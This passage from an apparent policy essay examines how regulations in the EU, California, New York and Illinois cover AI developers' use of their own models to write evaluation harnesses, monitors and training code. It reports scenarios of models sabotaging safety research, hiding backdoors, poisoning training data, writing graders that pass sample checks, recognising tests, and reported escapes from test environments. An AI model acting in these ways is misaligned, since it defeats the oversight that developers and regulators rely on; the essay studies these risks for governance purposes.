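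A fixed, qualified tool could also do the checking, accepting or rejecting code written by an unqualified model. *Generating Automotive Code* (2025) describes a framework for this in which engineers first specify mathematically what must be true before and after a function runs. For an emergency brake, the specification might require the brake command to be on whenever the speed is above zero and a collision is less than one second away. Software can then look for cases in which the model's code breaks that rule. *ESBMC* treats it as an open research question how much such filters can make up for an unpredictable model, and how the answer should depend on the safety level.

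Other researchers check AI-written code against the coding rules that carmakers and aircraft manufacturers use. *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) applied one set, MISRA C++, to programs from ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and two other assistants. *Generation and Verification* (2026) tested an assistant for safety-critical car software on 822 functions. It also compared the assistant's code with code people had written before the assistant existed, and tried the assistant with working engineers. It scored the code with simple pattern-matching programs and concluded that production use would still need the industry's established checkers.

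Coding rules catch only some mistakes. For example, the `needs_review` function skipped scores of exactly 80 but broke no rule about style or memory. In aviation, according to Pothon, using a program to check code against a coding standard counts only towards the requirement that the code follow that standard. Engineers still have to show separately that the code does what it should.

A mathematical checker needs a precise statement of what the code should do, and some oversight code is much easier to specify than the rest. An engineer can specify exactly when a time limit starts, or that a monitor must read every session. It is much harder to specify which answers would help someone make a weapon, so a mathematical checker is of little use for checking a grader that has to detect those answers.

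Verification also works best against accidental faults. IEC states that, beyond the initial hazard analysis, the 61508 series has no binding requirements of its own for malicious acts arising from a security risk, and it refers engineers to separate security standards. The 98% chance of finding the grader's fault with 40 examples holds only if the fault is accidental. A misaligned assistant that could guess what the examples looked like could write a faulty grader that handled all of them correctly.

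### How much code people can verify

The reply is a sound interpretation of the standards, but verifying everything takes time. Suppose five engineers can each spend four hours a day on careful verification, at 150 lines an hour. Together they can verify 3,000 lines a day. If coding assistants write 24,000 lines a day, the engineers will need eight days to verify each day's output.

Something like this happened at the software company that He and colleagues studied, where by the end nobody had reviewed about a third of the changes. That may be acceptable for customer-support software. An aircraft manufacturer that worked this way could not claim to have verified the assistant's output. It would have to use the assistant less or qualify it, which is probably impossible at present.

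An AI developer has a better option if most of its code is unrelated to oversight. If 5% of the 24,000 lines belong to harnesses, monitors and training pipelines, the team can verify those 1,200 lines in eight of its 20 available hours and treat the rest as ordinary software. ISO 26262 includes this step, since engineers assess a tool's impact before they spend effort on detection.

But the team has to know which lines make up the 5%. An assistant might write a small function that converts times between time zones for an internal calendar, and nobody would have reason to check it with special care. Months later, an engineer might use the same function in a monitor to select the previous day's sessions. If the function is wrong by an hour when the clocks change, the monitor could skip an hour of sessions, and the function would still be recorded as calendar code.

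## Rules that cover AI developers' internal use of their own models

The team overlooked the time-zone function because it had to decide in advance which code mattered for oversight. Lawmakers can remove the need for that decision by regulating the developer instead of each use. A company that trains models above a certain size or level of ability then has to assess the risks from those models as a whole, including its own staff's use of them. The same assessment covers debugging an evaluation harness and selling the model to the public, whether or not coding counts as a low-risk use.

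The EU and three US states have rules that cover AI developers' internal use of their own models. The rules use broad phrases such as "internal use", so their requirements for AI-written evaluation, monitoring or training code depend on the details.

### The EU code of practice

The AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, which comes from abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A code of practice describes one way to comply, and the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part. Signing the code is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers it attractive because EU regulators will assume that a company that follows the code complies with the Act. According to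 the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the European Commission can enforce the underlying rules from 2 August 2026.

Before a signatory puts a model on the market, it must prepare a report for the Commission's AI Office. Under Measure 7.1, the report must describe how the company has used the model and expects to use it, including its "use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". None of the state laws comes as close to naming oversight code. A developer whose model had debugged its own evaluation software, as Claude Opus 4.6 did, would have to mention that. A sentence might be enough, though, because Measure 7.1 does not require developers to say which files the model changed or who read them.

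The report must also explain how the company ran and scored its evaluations, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant one. In the hypothetical example, the timeout bug caused correct solutions to 12 of 200 tasks to be scored as failures. Five randomly chosen tasks would include at least one of those 12 about 27% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and 40 would raise the chance to about 94%, but someone would still have to notice the scoring error.

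The code also requires developers to leave a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for weaknesses in the assessment, such as tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability. Developers define their own risk tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, and choose the size of their margin. If the developer in the timeout example had set the threshold for its extra safeguard at 40% instead of 50%, the faulty score of 49% would still have triggered it.

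Developers may also have to report faults in training code. The changes that Measure 7.5 says the AI Office may need to know about include a chain of thought becoming harder for people to read. A developer that found its reward code had been grading the model's reasoning might therefore have to report it, at least if the reasoning had become less useful. Measure 7.6 requires an updated report when a developer has reason to think that its case for accepting a risk no longer holds, for example because the assessment was materially inaccurate. A serious harness bug could therefore require an updated report.

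The report's timing is less helpful for models that only staff use. Signatories must assess a model's systemic risks throughout its life, and may not continue to develop or use it if they consider those risks unacceptable. But they don't have to report on the model until it goes on the market. If a company spent six months using an unreleased model to write its monitors, the AI Office might not receive a report on that model until the six months were over. The office might learn of the plan earlier from the company's report on an existing model, because that report must outline how the company will use other AI models to develop the existing one further.

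A signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days if its model's involvement "directly or indirectly" led to it. That would arguably include a breach that succeeded because an AI-written monitor missed the intruder.

The code also requires companies to assign responsibility for managing risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities: overseeing risk management, owning the risks, supporting and monitoring the work, and giving assurance that it is adequate. Redwood Research had guessed that nobody at Anthropic was responsible for checking every training environment for leaked reasoning. A company that assigned ownership properly would have made a specific person responsible for that check.

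### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as a company that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, and a large frontier developer as one that also has annual revenue above $500 million. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it.

The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a frontier model "or use it extensively internally". It must also cover catastrophic risk from internal use, including "risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". The Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains that the law covers internal use because a model can create risks even if only the company's employees use it.

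Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the company must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a frontier model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

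Suppose a coding assistant writes a grader that fails to flag dangerous answers about biology. The developer trusts the low score and releases the new model, which then helps someone make a weapon. The developer's use of the assistant contributed to the harm, so this risk seems to fit the definition if it was foreseeable and material. The assistant didn't circumvent anything, but the law gives circumvention only as an example. A careful developer should therefore assess AI-written evaluation code, monitors and training pipelines.

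But SB 53 does not require a separate assessment of that code. If the company never makes one, it has nothing on the subject to summarise for the state. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee notes in its analysis that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for developers' disclosures.

The incident rules also cover deliberate interference better than mistakes. A developer must report within 15 days if a model deceives it to subvert monitoring in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk, even if nobody was hurt. But if a coding mistake makes a monitor skip a tenth of all sessions for a year, the developer has to report it only if serious harm follows.

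New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's law more closely, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* lists the same clause on internal use as California's. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is slightly stricter. California requires a framework that describes how a developer "approaches" each subject, while New York requires one that describes "in detail" how the developer "handles" it. In New York, developers must report critical incidents within 72 hours and need a new state office's agreement to report less often than every three months.

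That office can also make rules and consider additional reporting requirements. It probably wouldn't need a new law to require developers to describe how they check AI-written oversight code, but no such rule seems to exist yet.

### Audits in Illinois

Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 110 to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate. The law has the same clauses on internal use as the other two, and its requirement to have a framework takes effect on 1 January 2028.

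From the same date, large frontier developers must also hire an independent auditor every year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls this the most significant difference from California and New York, which don't require audits. Developers in those states must describe how they use third parties to assess risk, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* treats this as only a commitment that each company writes for itself. An earlier version of SB 53 required annual audits. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, they would have started in 2030 to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow.

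Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's framework and reporting requirements. The developer must provide all material reasonably necessary for this check, including unredacted documents, and the auditor must assess the developer's internal controls. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* adds that the auditor must have demonstrated competence in frontier model safety and that the developer can't make payment depend on the result.

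How much this helps with oversight code depends on what the developer has promised. Suppose a developer's framework commits it to having a person read every AI-written change to its evaluation harnesses, but in one year no one reads 200 of the 4,000 changes. An auditor who checks 60 of the changes at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one that no one read.

A second developer promises "appropriate review", but nobody reads any of its 4,000 changes. Its auditor could criticise the internal controls but would find it harder to identify a breach of its framework. A developer that fails to follow its own framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation, so the second developer's vague promise also carries less legal risk.

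| Rules | Must the developer assess AI-written oversight code? | Must it tell the regulator? | Does an outsider audit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Yes, where the code could affect a systemic risk | Yes, in general terms, once the model goes on the market | No specific audit, though outsiders may test the model |
| California, SB 53 | Probably, where a fault could contribute to a catastrophe | Only in a summary of any assessment it makes | No |
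| New York, RAISE Act | As in California, from 2027 | As in California, unless the state office requires more | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | As in California, from 2028 | As in California | Yes, from 2028, but mainly against the developer's own promises |

### What Anthropic's risk reports cover

Anthropic's published risk reports are examples of how a developer can assess internal use. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) describes the report for Claude Opus 4.6, which covers eight ways the model's autonomous actions could contribute to a later catastrophe. Four of them involve work on research, code or data at an AI developer. The model could do safety research slightly badly across many tasks, sabotage a particular safety project, hide backdoors in code to help later models, or poison those models' training data.

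Second-order effects are therefore central to the report, but each scenario involves a model that acts against its developer's wishes. Anthropic's later reports explicitly exclude honest mistakes, so they would not cover the timeout bug, even though it could lead to the same wrong decision about a release.

Another scenario is sabotage inside a different AI company that uses Claude. METR thought Anthropic's case should have stated that its low estimate assumes no other major developer uses Claude on a large scale with weaker safeguards. The state laws have a related gap, since their clauses on internal use cover a developer's use of "its" frontier models. Those clauses would not cover a developer's use of a competitor's assistant to write its test harness, although the developer would still have to assess the new model.

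### METR's judgment of the evidence

METR read an unredacted version of the Opus 4.6 report, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible", though it found several of the supporting arguments weak. Anthropic's main evidence that the model could not do too much on its own was the small staff survey, and METR did not think such a survey would reliably detect worrying new abilities.

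METR also said it was more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. A developer has no such evidence for a model that only its own staff have used. So an assessment of internal use before release has to depend more on tests, and therefore on the software that runs them.

Two of Anthropic's private answers concerned that kind of software. Anthropic's scan of training environments for incentives to seek power had failed to run on 4% of them. Anthropic staff then did a basic review of the missing environments, which largely settled METR's concern. Anthropic also said that its experiments on whether Opus 4.6 could complete secret side tasks had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more likely to expect undiscovered problems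 in the report's other experiments. That response seems right, but people who read only the risk report couldn't have made the same adjustment.

Anthropic also argued that Opus 4.6 had only a limited ability to reason without writing its thoughts down and to carry out complex long-term plans, and that these limits would make ambitious harm very difficult under the company's safeguards. METR agreed with this claim but found significant issues in the analysis behind it, and wrote that the report gave "very limited evidence upper-bounding the autonomous capabilities of Opus 4.6". Anthropic made a related claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests. METR was uncertain about this, partly because it expected models to recognise artificial test scenarios.

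A model's limited ability is a fairly weak basis for a low estimate of its risk. Each new model is likely to be more capable, so the argument gets weaker with every release. The developer also has to measure the limits, and if it does so with an evaluation harness that the model helped to write, a single fault in the harness could support the conclusion that the model was safe to use for such work.

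### Companies below the thresholds

The European Commission says the code's safety chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed there would be 5 to 15 such companies. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to limit the duties to companies at the frontier.

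Under the US state laws, a company that trains a model with 10²⁶ operations but has revenue of $400 million must publish basic information about its models and report critical incidents. It does not need a framework or have to send the state summaries on internal use. A company that trains only smaller models has no duties under these laws. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that the state may then need another law.

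Most organisations that use coding assistants don't train models. Suppose a hospital has an assistant write a program that warns nurses when an infusion pump is set too high. The program reads milligrams as micrograms, so it treats a dose as a thousandth of its real size and gives no warning. Medical device law may apply to the program, but none of the four sets of rules for frontier developers applies to the hospital.

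The assistant's own developer would probably not have to assess this risk either. The fault would not be a catastrophe under the state laws even if it killed 60 patients at once, because no frontier model would have helped with a weapon, committed a crime or evaded control. For the same reasons, the laws do not cover a bank's faulty fraud monitor or the monitor for the CV-screening system.

### Arguments for regulating the developer

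For the companies they cover, these rules remove a difficulty that the AI Act leaves in place. The company that sold the CV-screening system knew what its monitor was for, but only the assistant's maker could have known how often the assistant made such mistakes. A frontier developer that uses its own model is both its maker and its user, so it can look up the model's error rate, find out which version wrote a harness, and test the harness for its actual purpose.

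The rules also apply before a product exists. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) recounts how OpenAI models escaped from a test environment this year and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Claude models hacked three companies during Anthropic's tests. A duty to assess internal use plainly covers these tests, whereas classifying a product by its intended purpose would have been a poor guide to them.

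Few companies are above the thresholds, so regulators could also examine each one in some depth, which they could not do for every company that uses a coding assistant.

### Arguments against relying on it

The main objection is that developers largely assess themselves. Gioino quotes Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, who said that "we can't trust them completely to tell us about the safety of models". Chan suspects that companies' published evaluations may not reflect how they use their models. He also called the AI tools that investigators used to review the agents' records "super, super unreliable", which is a problem if developers plan to have AI do more of the assessment.

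The laws in all three states prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempt reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that sincerely reported a score of 49%, unaware of the timeout bug, would probably not have broken these laws.

A single assessment of everything can also be too general to reveal a particular fault. If a developer merges 100,000 AI-written changes in three months and 5% of them affect oversight code, its summary has to cover 5,000 changes. The summary can describe how the company reviews those changes, but it won't show that one of them starts a clock too early.

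A supporter could answer that no regulator could read 5,000 changes either, and that the law is meant to make the developer build a process that catches such faults. This is reasonable if somebody tests the process. An auditor could ask a developer to plant ten faults in copies of its harnesses and count how many its reviewers find. The Illinois law would allow an auditor to consider such a test when assessing internal controls, but doesn't require one.
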